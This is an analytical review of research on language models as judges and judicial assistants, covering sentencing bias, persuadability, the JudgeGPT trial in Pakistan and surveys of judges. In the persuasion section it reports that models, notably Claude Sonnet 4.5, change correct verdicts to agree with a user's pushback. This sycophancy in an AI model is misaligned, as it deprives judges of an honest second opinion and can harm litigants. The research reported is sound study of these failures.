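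*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on grading texts, for example for toxicity. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeating the question, adding random characters to the instructions or swapping the order of two arguments changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts on average. The researchers had picked items that were likely to make graders uncertain, so the rate on ordinary items is probably lower.

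Stable answers can also be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 30 questions about contracts 12 times each, with some changes to the format. It gave the same answer every time to 25 of them, and four of those answers were wrong. A judge can learn from repeated runs that a case is close for the model, but agreement between runs is weak evidence that the answer is right.

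*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that people disagree with one another much more than models do, even across different model families, settings and prompts. A defender of models could cite this as evidence that people are inconsistent too, but, as with the retired judges' sentences, disagreement between people does not show how often one judge would change sides on a repeated question.

### Sixty-five details that should not affect a sentence

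The largest counterfactual test of models as judges is in *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its dataset, JudiFair, starts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. Legal experts defined 65 details, which the paper calls labels, with 161 possible values in total. Combining every value with every judgment gives 177,100 versions of the facts.

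Twenty-five of the labels concern the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or savings. The other 40 concern the procedure, including the level of the court, the type of defence lawyer, whether the court broadcast the trial, and the judge's age or religion. For each version, the researchers replaced or added a sentence. For example, "Defendant has no savings" replaced a sentence saying the defendant had a million yuan. They left out cases where a detail could legally matter, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. The model had to act as a Chinese judge and return the charge, the verdict and the sentence in months, without explanation.

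Of the 16 models, 15 ran at temperature zero in the main analysis. Hu and colleagues measured three things.

Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which the output changes when a detail changes:

inconsistency = Σ (wₗ × pₗ) ÷ Σ wₗ

Here pₗ is that share for label l, and wₗ is a weight for the number of usable cases. The results ranged from 7.5% for GLM-4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B, with a median of 17%. But the formula does not subtract changes that would occur from running the same version twice. At temperature 1, where the models choose their words more randomly, inconsistency was between 28% and 84%. Some of the inconsistency at temperature zero is probably also ordinary instability.

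Bias means that the changes go in one direction. The researchers estimated it with a regression that compares each case with other versions of itself:

ln(months + 1) = effect of the detail + effect of the case + random error

Random changes tend to cancel out over a thousand cases, so this measure is much less affected by instability. Depending on the model, between 12 and 39 of the 65 labels had a statistically significant effect at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce fewer than ten. For 14 of the 15 models, the number was too high to be plausibly explained by chance. Personal characteristics had significant effects more often than other details did, and procedural details had them slightly more often than details about the crime.

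Most of the individual effects were modest. GLM-4's sentences were about 5% shorter for a defendant without savings, and about 8% shorter if the file described the judge as homosexual. Its sentences were also about 3% shorter for women than for men, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's were about 11% longer for women, which adds four months to a three-year term. Hu and colleagues describe leniency towards women as the general pattern, in line with research on human courts, but in their own results the direction depends on the model, so a court could not correct for this with one general adjustment.

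Two of the labels that most often affected the sentence were the level of the court and whether the defendant had been under compulsory measures, such as detention, before trial. Neither should lengthen a sentence in itself. But both can indicate how serious the crime was, since more serious cases tend to go to higher courts, for example, and a model trained on judgments may use them that way. This is still a fault, because the facts of the crime are already in the file, but it differs from prejudice against a group. The judge's savings are a stranger case, since real files do not mention them. A model may give that detail more weight because it is unusual.

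The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, tests whether the model's errors are larger for one group than for another. The regression is the same except that the outcome variable is now the absolute difference in months between the model's sentence and the court's. Suppose the court imposed 150 months. A model that gives a man 100 months and a woman 200 is biased, but its errors are both 50 months. If it gives the man 140 and the woman 200, the errors are 10 and 50 months, so it is also imbalanced. The researchers report significant imbalances in 14 of the 15 models.

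Much of the imbalance in this finding probably reflects the models' bias toward harsh sentences rather than a separate problem. The average percentage error was 219%, which is possible only if the models' sentences were often far too long. When a model's sentence is already too long, any detail that lengthens it also increases the error.

### Why better predictions came with more bias

The models with the smallest errors tended to have the highest number of biased labels. Phi 4 was wrong by 48 months on average, one of the two best results, and had 39 biased labels, the most of any model. LFM 40B was wrong by 111 months on average and had 12 biased labels.

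Hu and colleagues explain that the models learn from past sentences, which are biased, so a model that reproduces those sentences closely also reproduces their bias. In an invented example, courts have sentenced local defendants to 12 months for a certain theft and defendants from other provinces to 14. A model that copies this pattern makes no errors but has a bias of two months. Giving everyone 13 months would remove the bias but make every prediction wrong by a month.

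The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A model whose answers vary randomly will have large errors, and the same randomness makes bias harder to detect statistically. LFM 40B was the most inconsistent model, which may be why so few of its biases reached significance. The correlation between average error and the number of biased labels is −0.70 across all 15 models, but without LFM 40B the published figures give −0.42, which is no longer statistically significant. Learning from past judgments also cannot explain every bias, since Chinese judgments do not normally record anyone's sexual orientation.

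Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute the wider idea that fairness has to reduce accuracy. They studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending, and found racial bias in its data that AI models made worse. They argue that fairness constraints can improve decisions. In the theft example, the model that gives everybody 13 months is less accurate only if one accepts the two extra months as correct.

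The models in JudiFair date from January 2024 to January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized. Newer models in the sample were no less biased than older ones, but a single year of releases is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on a small scale, with ten usable runs per version. In a discrimination claim, the models awarded roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, compared with 3 times in earlier research on people. Changing an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale moved the models' rating of how likely a death sentence was by at most 0.6 points out of 10, compared with a human benchmark of 1.5.

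This suggests that prestige still affects newer models, though perhaps less than it affects people. But the human figures come from separate studies with different cases. A company's prestige may also indicate its size, which can be legally relevant to some kinds of damages.

### Public opinion in the file

In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI* (AAAI 2026), Xie, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of outside pressure instead of a personal detail. They took 10,000 Chinese labour judgments from 2019 to 2021, removed the reasons and the orders, and had five models decide how much the employer should pay. They also collected about 310,000 comments on labour issues from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In a second round, they gave the models statistics on these comments, such as the number on a topic and the share that were negative. On every topic, about three quarters or more of the comments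 were negative.

The average awards, as a multiple of what the real court had ordered, were as follows.

| Model | Without opinion data | With opinion data |
|---|---|---|
| Farui-plus | 1.85 | 3.87 |
| ChatGLM-4 9B | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.52 | 1.78 |

All five models awarded too much to begin with, and all then awarded even more. The size of the increase is much less certain. Awards by Farui-plus, a specialized legal model, seem to have doubled overall, but that figure is a simple average of nine occupational groups, and one group accounts for most of the increase. For elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, its awards rose from 1.4 to 16.7 times the court's. Without that group, the average rises only from 1.9 to 2.3 times. In service and sales jobs, its awards fell from 5.2 to 1.7 times the court's.

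Xie and colleagues also report the ratio of the error after the opinion data to the error before, with averages between 62 and 560. These averages can overstate the change, because the ratio becomes very large when the first answer was nearly right. If the court awarded 10,000 yuan and the model's award went from 10,010 to 11,000, the ratio would be 100, although the award rose by only about a tenth.

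A more basic problem is that the design changed at least two things at once. The first prompt told the model to apply labour law strictly and ignore outside factors. In the second round, the opinion data replaced the original judicial context, including that instruction, so the study cannot separate the effect of the angry comments from that of removing the instruction. A cleaner test would keep the instruction and compare negative comments with positive ones.

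The models are also old. In the more recent civil-court simulation, pressure from public opinion lowered the judge agent's score, but so did almost every other change. *Jagged Judges* comes closest to a check on newer models. When the researchers falsely told a model that three independent reviewers disagreed with its verdict, about 27% of verdicts changed immediately, more than after any other single challenge. Those were grading tasks, however. A court would rarely paste public comments into a prompt, but an agent with web search could easily come across them while researching a well-known dispute, and the parties could not respond unless the court told them what the agent had found.

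### When one side has the better advocate

Suttle and Lillis varied the quality of the argument, which should sometimes matter. Their study tests persuadability directly, which the civil-court simulation did not. They released a first version in April 2026 and later extended it considerably.

The 15 split appeals come in equal numbers from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments. In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, written by two different advocates. Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, each was equally likely to argue the stronger side. If the choice of advocate had no effect on the judge model's decisions, each advocate should win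 about half of its trials.

Pairwise persuadability measures the departure from this even split for two advocates:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Pairwise persuadability is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won out of the n they argued against each other. It is 0 if they won equally often and 0.5 if one of them always won. Maximum persuadability is the highest pairwise value, usually that of the strongest advocate against the weakest. Population persuadability is the sum of |m₁ − m₂| over all pairs, divided by twice the total number of trials.

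The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Three advocates argue before one judge model, with 40 trials per pair.

| Pair | Wins | Pairwise persuadability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 28 to 12 | 16 ÷ 80 = 0.20 |
| A against C | 32 to 8 | 24 ÷ 80 = 0.30 |
| B against C | 22 to 18 | 4 ÷ 80 = 0.05 |

The maximum is 0.30, meaning A wins 80% of its trials against C. Population persuadability is (16 + 24 + 4) ÷ 240, or 0.18.

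Suttle and Lillis tested 20 set-ups as judges, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows nine of the 20. Its last two columns come from follow-up tests, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

| Judge model | Population | Maximum | Winner changes if the order of the sides is reversed | Decision changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
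| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.11 | 0.17 | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 0.19 | 0.40 | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 0.32 | 26% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 22% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.20 | 0.35 | 27% | 82% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 58% | 82% |

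Every set-up was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. GPT-5.1 was generally the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the maximum score was 0.23, which means the stronger advocate won 73% of the trials. With DeepSeek's chat model as the judge, the stronger advocate won 90%. The population scores are a little inflated, because with roughly 100 trials per pair, a judge model that ignored the advocates would still score about 0.04 by chance.

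A model can get a low persuadability score without judging the arguments well. GPT-5 nano appears to be the least persuadable, but reversing the order of the two sides changed its decision in 58% of trials. Neither advocate gained much, seemingly because the model could not tell their arguments apart. The stronger models scored low because their decisions were firmer. When Suttle and Lillis gave each model only an argument against its earlier decision, the stronger models mostly kept their decisions, while GPT-5 nano usually reversed its own.

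The order of the sides should never matter, but Suttle and Lillis conclude that it affected nearly all the models more than ordinary instability would explain. This is doubtful for some of the best models. A model that gives its usual answer in 92% of runs can give different answers in up to 15% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so noise alone may explain Gemini's 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much steadier without arguments, and noise would explain at most about 6 of its 18 percentage points.

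### What made arguments succeed

A model that responds to legal substance is less worrying than one that responds to style. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to distinguish the two, and found some evidence of responses to substance.

In one test, some advocates were given a summary of the arguments from the real case. If substance mattered, the summary should help, especially for a weak advocate. When the same advocate model argued against itself with and without the summary, the version with the summary won more often in all eight combinations tested. The effect was usually small, with win rates between 51% and 68%, and it was larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-5.1. Persuadability also tended to be highest in American cases and lowest in Irish ones. Models probably contain more information about American law, so they may be better at recognizing a good American argument.

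Other results are harder to explain by legal persuasion alone. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and, like the judge models, both preferred GPT-5.1's overall, but neither ranked GPT-4o last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, barely more than chance, so it is hard to say which arguments the models should have preferred.

The number of arguments had a small effect that varied by model. The Qwen models favoured the side that made more arguments, and Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them, so this result does not show that purpose is a bad argument.

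### When being moved by an argument is a fault

The right to be heard would be worthless if no argument could change the judge's mind, so some persuadability is desirable. Suttle and Lillis decline to say how persuadable a judge should be, which they regard as a political question.

The reason a decision changes is a better guide to whether the change is a fault than how much it changes. If the printer's advocate points out that the restaurant's owner approved the proofs, and the other side has overlooked this, the decision ought to change, because the point is relevant and the restaurant can answer it. If both advocates discuss the proofs and the printer wins because its paragraph is more fluent or comes last, the change is a fault. It is also a fault if a skilled advocate can win a case that the law clearly decides the other way. The study does not test for this last fault, because real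 judges had disagreed on all its cases.

Even newer models have difficulty changing their verdicts only when an argument is sound. In *Jagged Judges*, repeated scripted objections changed between 25% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, and another model that adapted its objections changed 62% to 91%. Where a correct answer existed, most changes were away from it. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest of the nine models when the researchers repeated or reworded a question, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure, which a court would have missed if it had tested the model only by repeating questions.

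These objections came from one side only, so they resemble a judge arguing with a chatbot more than they resemble a hearing. Suttle and Lillis found a similar weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model changed its decision in 11% of cases when it simply received an opposing argument, and in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. They attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which training for helpfulness can produce. If a judge pushes back on a draft, the model may therefore just agree instead of offering a second opinion.

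A model given both sides' arguments has no single user to please, though this may not be enough for every model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human non-experts with AI judges, using Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. As its title states, debate helped the people correct their judgments, but not the weaker models.

When a judge model is easily persuaded, the software each party uses can affect who wins. Suppose the printer drafts its submissions with the newest model and the restaurant's owner uses an old free one. In a close case, the results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o suggest that the printer could win roughly 70% of the time before the better judge models and up to 90% before the most persuadable, whichever side the law slightly favoured. Parties already have lawyers of unequal ability, and AI may even narrow the gap for people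 who would otherwise have no help. Suttle and Lillis did not give the same arguments to human judges, so their results cannot show whether a model would make the existing inequality worse.

However, the printer would have a new advantage if the court used a model that anyone can buy. It could submit a hundred drafts to that model in advance and file the one that wins most often. No lawyer can test drafts on a human judge this way, and the restaurant would see only the final version.

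## Trials with working judges who use an AI assistant

Judges in Pakistan have used an AI assistant in their own cases, whereas the models' decisions in the experiments described so far were not binding. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with the country's judiciary and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The participants had volunteered and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges.

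Pakistani courts have a strong reason to want help. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 22 in the European Union, and participating judges decided about 115 cases a month on average. The judges remained responsible for every decision.

### How JudgeGPT and the training worked

JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that retrieves text from 128,292 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes. The software divides these documents into passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When a judge asks a question, the software turns it into search terms and ranks the passages by how well their words match. It gives the model the question and the ten best matches, and the model writes an answer with footnotes that open the source passages.

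The model has hidden instructions to cite only cases from these passages, which should make invented cases rarer and easier to spot. But a search by matching words can miss a precedent that is worded differently, so a judge who asks about misprinted menus might not get the leading case on defective goods. Mehmood and colleagues do not report how often JudgeGPT cited a wrong or invented case.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
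|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted-training group is so large because the judicial academy wanted more judges to have both the tool and the course. The course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check the output against the sources. The control group's course was similar in length and led to the same kind of certificate, so the attention participants received should not alone explain differences between the groups.

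### What judges asked for

Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had entered more than 200 prompts each on average, about four times as many as judges with general training. Giving judges an account alone therefore had a limited effect. The number of people who logged in also fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, although there were more accounts by then. Some judges may have switched to newer chatbots.

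In a survey, judges with targeted training were 13 percentage points more likely than the control group to say that they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. This result is less certain because the targeted-training group started in three waves, in March 2024, September 2024 and February 2025, while both other groups started in February 2025. The trial's analysis plan, also titled *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), shows that the first two waves came from an earlier round of registration. For the third wave, which started with the other groups, the increase was 8 points and not statistically significant.

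In the control group, 55% already used generative AI frequently. The experiment therefore measures what JudgeGPT and its course add to the tools judges can get elsewhere, rather than the difference between AI and no AI.

In the chat logs, on average, 40% of a judge's conversations included general legal questions, 17% included requests to improve existing text, 15% requests for new text and 12% searches for statutes or cases. In 8%, the judge asked what the outcome of a specific case should be. Targeted training led judges to use the assistant more for editing and summaries and less for general legal questions, which they had been warned were prone to hallucination.

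A language model also classified how much work the judge handed over in each conversation. In 55% of conversations the judge was looking for information, and in 17% the judge had already settled the content and only wanted the text produced or corrected. In another 18% the judge handed over substantive work, supplying little beyond the facts and asking JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, find the reasons or write the order. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

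JudgeGPT's users had about 135,000 conversations by May 2026. If 18% is typical, users handed over work of this kind in roughly 24,000 of those conversations. The logs do not record what the judges did with the answers. Some may have wanted a second opinion on a case they had already decided, and others may have rejected the advice. Still, judges may not have made every decision themselves, even though they kept the power to decide.

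### Where the 1,848 extra cases come from

Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated the share of judges in each of 118 districts who belonged to the first wave of 487, and tested whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases in 2024:

cases resolved = b × share in first wave × (1 in 2024, 0 in earlier years) + district effect + year effect + controls + error

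The district effect accounts for permanent differences between districts, and the year effect for nationwide changes. The estimate of b was 9,239. At the median exposure, 20% of a district's judges were in the first wave, so the estimated gain is 0.20 × 9,239, or 1,848 cases a year. This is 6.3% of the average district's 29,201 cases.

Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) describes the result as a 6.3% increase in the median district. But a few very large courts raise the average. The median number of cases resolved is only 11,731, so 1,848 more cases would be an increase of about 16%. Either the gain in smaller districts was remarkably large, or the increase of 1,848 cases does not apply to every district.

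The estimate also doesn't compare the three groups. The general-training and control groups started in February 2025, after the period the case statistics cover. The first wave had both JudgeGPT and targeted training, so the estimate cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. Judges in the second wave got access in September 2024 but counted as untreated for the whole year.

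Random assignment only partly protects this comparison from bias, because it determined which of the 979 early volunteers got access first but not how many judges volunteered in each district. A district with many enthusiastic judges would tend to have a higher share in the first wave, and it might have resolved more cases in 2024 anyway. Reassuringly, Mehmood and colleagues found no significant relationship between the share and earlier caseloads. They controlled for the numbers of sitting judges and vacancies, but not for the number of volunteers.

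The national figures are also volatile. Pakistan's district courts closed 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. Year effects remove changes shared by all districts, but a change that affected some districts more than others could easily be larger than 6%.

A rough check suggests that the estimate may be too high. In their cost calculation, Mehmood and colleagues convert it to 462 extra cases a year for each judge in the first wave, a third more than before. By week 40, judges with targeted training had entered a little over 200 prompts each, so each prompt would have had to produce about two extra resolved cases on average. That is a lot to expect, but it is possible, since a judge can reuse a good template in many similar cases and the course may have helped in other ways.

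The paper's summary statistics also report, without explanation, an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of treated judges, although a share cannot exceed 1. The first wave included 487 of roughly 2,400 sitting judges, so the average should be about 0.20. The result is unaffected if the mistake is only in the table, but if the main analysis used these values, a few districts could account for most of the estimated gain.

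The gain remained positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, and it was much larger than the effects they found after randomly reshuffling the treatment 1,000 times. But the original registration, which focused on use, attitudes and the text of judgments, did not list district case numbers as an outcome. The researchers added them when the records became available. The experiment provides some evidence that JudgeGPT with training increases output, but the figure of 1,848 cases is tentative.

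The estimate that each dollar spent on running JudgeGPT saves $38.50 calls for the same caution. It assumes that eight judges with the tool can replace ten without it. No court cut any posts, and the calculation leaves out the labour needed to build and maintain the system.

### Appeals and writing quality

To check whether judgments got worse as more cases were resolved, Mehmood and colleagues first looked at appeals. There were about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and at the median exposure the estimated decrease was about 0.17 per 1,000, or less than 1%. This decrease was not significant at the 5% level, and the evidence for it was even weaker after the strictest correction for testing several outcomes.

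The result is some evidence that judges did not issue many obviously bad judgments. But it covers only appeals within the district courts in the first year, and cases can take years to get through the higher courts. It also does not show how many appeals succeeded. Many people with good grounds never appeal. For example, if a judge overlooked the misprinted menus, the restaurant's owner might pay the extra €1,000 because a lawyer would cost more.

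The researchers also wanted to compare the judgments, but Pakistan does not systematically digitize lower-court judgments. The judges therefore submitted about 4,000 of their own, from before and after the training, as part of the course. A judge who has just taken a course on drafting with AI may well submit an unusually polished example, so the collection may not represent ordinary work.

GPT-5-mini then compared earlier and later judgments by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. This analysis included only 259 judges, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level. It was not significant under a test better suited to such limited data (p = 0.19).

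Mehmood said in an article republished by Telkom University that having legal experts evaluate large numbers of judgments was infeasible. Instead, two Pakistani lawyers each assessed the same 90 pairs of judgments. Excluding ties, they agreed with GPT in 70.6% of comparisons and with each other in 73.0%, where guessing would give 50%. By this measure, GPT was almost as good as a second lawyer, but the lawyers disagreed with each other in more than a quarter of comparisons. The judgments in each pair also came from different cases, so one may have read better only because its case was easier.

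Neither GPT nor the lawyers received the case files. They could assess whether a judgment was well reasoned on its own terms, but not whether its findings matched the evidence or whether it ignored a party's main argument. A fluent judgment that left out the misprints could have won the comparison.

The length and readability of the text hardly changed. Both groups with access made an estimated three or so fewer citations to statutes and precedents than the control group, which averaged seven. Neither decrease was significant alone, but a joint test found evidence of an effect (p = 0.04). The decrease could reflect more concise writing or weaker legal support.

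A detection program classified 15% of the control group's text as AI-generated. The share was about 9 percentage points higher with targeted training and 28 points higher with general training, though the second estimate is very uncertain. Judges who got the tool without instruction may have copied more of its output. The paper is inconsistent about whether this harmed quality. According to its ethics appendix, access alone may make opinions worse, but the published estimate is positive and too imprecise to show whether access helped or harmed.

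### When reviewers see the machine's answer first

The Pakistani experiment did not test whether judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. Researchers can test this in laboratory studies because they can establish the right answer in advance. They look for two effects in particular.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Anchoring is the influence of an initial number or suggestion on a person's later estimate. Suppose a model drafts an order for the full €4,000 because it missed the misprints. A judge who has the photographs but signs the order anyway shows automation bias. A judge who notices the misprints but deducts only €500, when they would have deducted €1,000 without the draft, shows anchoring.

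*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, distinguishes automation bias from anchoring by comparing each participant's estimates with and without AI. It counts new errors after the advice as automation bias and a systematic shift towards the AI's figure as anchoring. The same method would work for judges' decisions on sentences or damages.

Judges are susceptible to anchoring. The review *Man and machine* (2026) lists several studies that found anchoring in legal decisions, and Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study in which anchoring and framing influenced 167 US federal magistrate judges. These studies concern judges' biases in general, not drafts from a language model, but a sentence or sum proposed in such a draft is the kind of number that can act as an anchor.

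The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people, not judges, did a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. The Pakistani training may therefore have made judges less likely to correct errors, since it raised their support for AI by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. But the course also taught them to verify answers, and nobody measured which influence was stronger.

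*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes the experiment closest to court work, which concerns debt claims in Los Angeles. Only 6% of defendants there respond. Court staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each. When a defendant doesn't respond, this review might be the only check on the claim.

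The researchers first audited 188 default judgments the court had granted. Of these, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, 10% awarded too large a sum, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. The court made these mistakes without the researchers' AI tool, so human review was already unreliable when reviewers had so little time.

The team then built an assistant based on GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it finds the relevant pages, extracts quotations and recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied. Ordinary software checks that the quotations appear in the file, and the reviewer can see them highlighted on the page. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Randomly selected students saw the assistant's recommendations.

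| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence of an agreement | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

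On average, the assistant raised the students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and shortened the review of each requirement by 13 seconds, or 26%. The students caught most of its mistakes but showed automation bias, accepting some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues found that correct advice helped more than wrong advice hurt.

Most of the improvement came from the assistant itself. Averaged over the seven requirements, the students scored 88% alone, the assistant 93% alone and the two together 94%. Human review added about one point to the assistant's score, a difference that was not statistically significant. When checking whether the request matched the claim, students with the assistant did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

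It is also unclear how much the assistant helped with the most serious defects. Eleven reviews in each group involved a defect that should have prevented the judgment. Students without the assistant rejected eight of the eleven, and students with it rejected nine. The improvement was clearer where the creditor had asked for too much money. Correct rejections there rose from 11 out of 18 without the assistant to 17 out of 18 with it.

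Court staff know the task better than these students, but they have less than half the time and no standard checklist. The program also marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which may have affected the slower, unassisted group more. Above all, the questions had yes-or-no answers that a quotation could usually confirm. A judge reviewing the reasons in a draft has a harder task, because no single quotation can show whether the owner's approval of the proofs excuses the misprints.

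The usefulness of AI assistance seems to depend on its form. According to earlier research that Worledge and colleagues summarise, free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong recommendations, while evidence that users can check may reduce this reliance. In a trial with 206 law students, highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

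### What a signature can and cannot secure

None of these experiments gave working judges a draft judgment with known errors, which would be the most direct test of human review. The R Street Institute blames automation bias for faulty rulings that two US federal judges had to withdraw, but such cases do not show how often judges catch errors before signing.

A rule that a human must sign ensures that someone with legal authority takes responsibility for the judgment. How much it improves accuracy depends on how the judge reviews the draft:

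errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Here e is the share of drafts with a serious error, c is the share of those errors that the judge corrects, and s is the share of sound drafts that the judge makes worse. Suppose 5% of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and the judge corrects 60% of those but spoils 0.5% of the sound ones. About 25 judgments would then be faulty, half as many as without review. If the judge corrects only 20%, about 45 would be faulty, about five fewer than without review. These numbers are invented because no study has measured c for judges reviewing generated drafts.

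Time per case is one likely influence on c. Judges with JudgeGPT did not report working longer hours. If they really resolved a third more cases in the same time, the average time per case fell by a quarter. This would be harmless if they spent less time typing and formatting, but not if they spent less time reading the evidence. Courts that adopt AI to clear a backlog will be tempted to use all the saved time for more cases, leaving none for checking drafts.

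How much judges rely on an AI assistant may also depend on their experience with it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) sets out formal models of how judges respond to algorithmic recommendations. In one, judges follow recommendations more often when a larger share of their cases come with one. In another, they follow them less often after seeing more errors. If both are right, a short trial in which only some cases come with a draft could underestimate how much judges would rely on drafts if every case came with one. Judges might also become less likely to catch an assistant's remaining errors as it becomes more accurate.

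Judges could resist anchoring better if they wrote down their own figure and reasons before opening the draft, because a judge who reads the draft first may never form an independent view of the sum. In the invoice claim, a judge who has already written "€3,000, because a quarter of the menus were wrong" will notice if the draft orders €4,000.

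## How judges use AI now and the faulty rulings that followed

Outside experiments, judges mostly choose their own tools, so surveys are the main source on how common AI use is. In the most careful survey, which covers American federal judges, most respondents had tried an AI tool at work by December 2025, but hardly any said they used one to draft rulings. Judges' answers may miss some AI use by their staff. In the two best-documented faulty rulings, a law clerk had used the tool in one and an intern in the other.

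### What federal judges say they do

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a five-minute questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges of the US bankruptcy, trial and appeal courts. Of those sampled, 112 replied.

About 62% of these judges had used at least one of the 12 listed tools in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The AI research tools in Westlaw, a legal database, were more popular than ChatGPT (38% against 29%). Thirty percent of judges said they used AI for legal research, and 16% for reviewing documents. Only two of 110 judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents for filing, such as orders and opinions. Two said they used it to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform decisions.

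The survey's main weakness is its response rate of 22%. The reported margin of error of nine percentage points covers only random sampling error and assumes that the judges who replied resemble those who did not. Judges who like AI may have been keener to answer, while some who use it quietly may have preferred not to. If none of the other 390 judges used AI, the share of users in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither is likely, but if the judges who did not reply were half as likely to use AI as those who did, users would be a minority, at 38%. Response rates also ranged from 34% among bankruptcy judges to 12% among appeal judges, only six of whom answered.

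The figure for drafting is even less certain. Only two of 110 respondents reported using AI for this, so chance alone leaves a range of about 0.2% to 6%, or roughly 4 to 110 of all federal judges. The questionnaire also went out only weeks after two judges had publicly admitted that AI caused errors in their orders, which may have discouraged others from reporting that they used it. Fifteen judges also contradicted themselves by saying that they did not use AI in their work just after naming a tool that they used at least occasionally.

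Forty percent of the judges also said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and some said they did not know what their staff used. A third of the judges permitted AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it without a ban, and 24% had no official policy. Most had either not been offered AI training by the court administration or were not sure whether they had.

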